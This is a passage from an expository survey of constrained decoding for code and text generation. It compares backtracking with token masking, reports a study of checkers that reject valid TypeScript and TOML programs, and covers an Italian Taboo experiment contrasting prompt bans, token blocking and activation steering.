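| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% | 18.9% | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7% | 10.3% | 45.4% | 15.9% | 29.8% | 41.4% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.9% | 21.2% | 60.9% | 19.6% | 34.4% | 46.8% |

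In the artificial examples, the models had no information about which version was in use. The checker supplied it by blocking names that didn't exist. Still, AdapTrack chose a different function than the original programmer did in more than half of the GitHub files. Even with a checker, the model has to choose the right function from those that exist.

On the artificial examples, AdapTrack made about 60% more calls to the model than masking did. It kept most of its benefit when it could go back no more than four or eight tokens.

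### When the checker rejects good programs

AdapTrack assumes that the checker blocks only what it should. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied what happens when it also rejects valid programs. They describe the problem with three sets:

- **The model language:** programs the model is reasonably likely to write.
- **The target language:** programs that are valid and that the user would accept.
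- **The constrained language:** programs the checker permits.

A checker is sound if it permits only programs in the target language, and complete if it permits all of them. The researchers measure how well the three sets match as follows:

alignment = number of programs in all three sets / number of programs in at least one set

Masking works worst when the checker rejects a valid program that the model would probably write. The model then has to write something to which it would normally assign a low probability.

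To measure the effect, the researchers used a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which the programmer can declare what type of data each variable holds. The checker blocks type errors, but it also rejects some valid features, such as a call to a function that the program defines further down. Six models each solved 159 programming problems ten times. These are the shares of programs that passed all their tests, at the setting with the least randomness:

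| Model | No constraint | With the checker | Ran out of time or tokens with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |

Every model did worse with the checker. Programs that ran out of time or tokens explain part of the drop, but only 3.5 of the 10 points Qwen-2.5-32B lost.

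One failure follows the same pattern as matrix_power. A model started to call isPalindrome, a function it was going to define later. The checker blocked the name after "is", so the model wrote isNaN instead, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program had no type errors but gave wrong answers.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack with a corrected version of the same checker. On the same 159 problems, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 65.4% without a constraint, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with AdapTrack, which is only about eight more problems than with masking. On another set of problems, StarCoder2 did best with no constraint (56.7%), followed by AdapTrack (54.4%) and masking (52.1%). Going back can reduce the distortion, but it can't recover a valid program that the checker forbids.

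Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models to write programs the checker accepts. With the checker on, Qwen-2.5-32B improved from 72.3% to 77.6%, but it still did better without the checker (82.0%). After training, Gemma-2-2B did almost as well with the checker as without it, but mainly because its score without the checker fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training data also included some of the test problems, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

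A complete checker gave better results. The researchers built one for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, then made it incomplete by banning the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows how often the models produced exactly the right file:

| Model | No constraint | Complete checker | Space before "=" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
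| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete checker helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors to begin with. Banning a single optional space ruined nearly all of the largest model's answers. About 97% of its runs reached the limit of 60 seconds or 512 tokens, mostly the time limit, so it might have finished more files with more time. Banning comments made almost no difference to any model.

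For a method constraint, the target language contains only programs that use the required method. A checker that blocks calls to sorted() can therefore be complete even though it rejects working programs. A checker that blocks every name containing "sort" is incomplete because it also rejects harmless variable names such as unsorted_numbers.

### Prompting, blocking and changing the model's internal state

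The Taboo study, *Don't Say It!*, compared a ban in the prompt with more direct ways to enforce it. Two small models described the words on 194 Italian game cards while avoiding the forbidden words and others with the same root. Besides prompting, the researchers tried three methods:

- **Blocking in advance:** before the model starts, the software bans every token that could form part of a forbidden word.
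- **Blocking during writing:** the software checks each complete word. If the word is forbidden, it goes back to the start of that word and blocks the token that began it.
- **Changing the internal state:** the software finds a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with each forbidden word. It then pushes the activity away from those patterns as the model writes.

The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules. The researchers changed the internal state only in gemma-3-4b-it.

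| Method | gemma-3-4b-it | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Changing the internal state | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

Blocking did better than prompting except when gpt-oss-20b reasoned first. In that case, most of the failures with blocking were descriptions that contained the target word itself, which players can't say but the software hadn't blocked. The model used the target word in 7.7% of descriptions with blocking in advance and 12.4% with blocking during writing, compared with 2.1% with a ban in the prompt. Adding the target word to the blocked list would probably remove most of these failures.

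Blocking tokens in advance can also ban far too many. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. Because "per" and "la" are common short words, the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including parts of many unrelated words. Checking complete words avoids this, but the software sometimes has to rewrite part of the description.

Changing the internal state worked worst. In a sample that people read, the model also slipped into another language in 45% of the descriptions produced this way, compared with 6% for blocking and none for prompting. Some descriptions may therefore have followed the rules only because a ban on Italian words doesn't cover English or French.

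People guessed the target word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking, 31% with a changed internal state, and 23% with a ban in the prompt. The percentages suggest counts of 24 of 63, 9 of 29 and 15 of 64, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The results give no sign that blocking made the descriptions less useful. Blocking might do more harm in programs, because a forbidden function may have no good replacement, while a forbidden word usually has a synonym.
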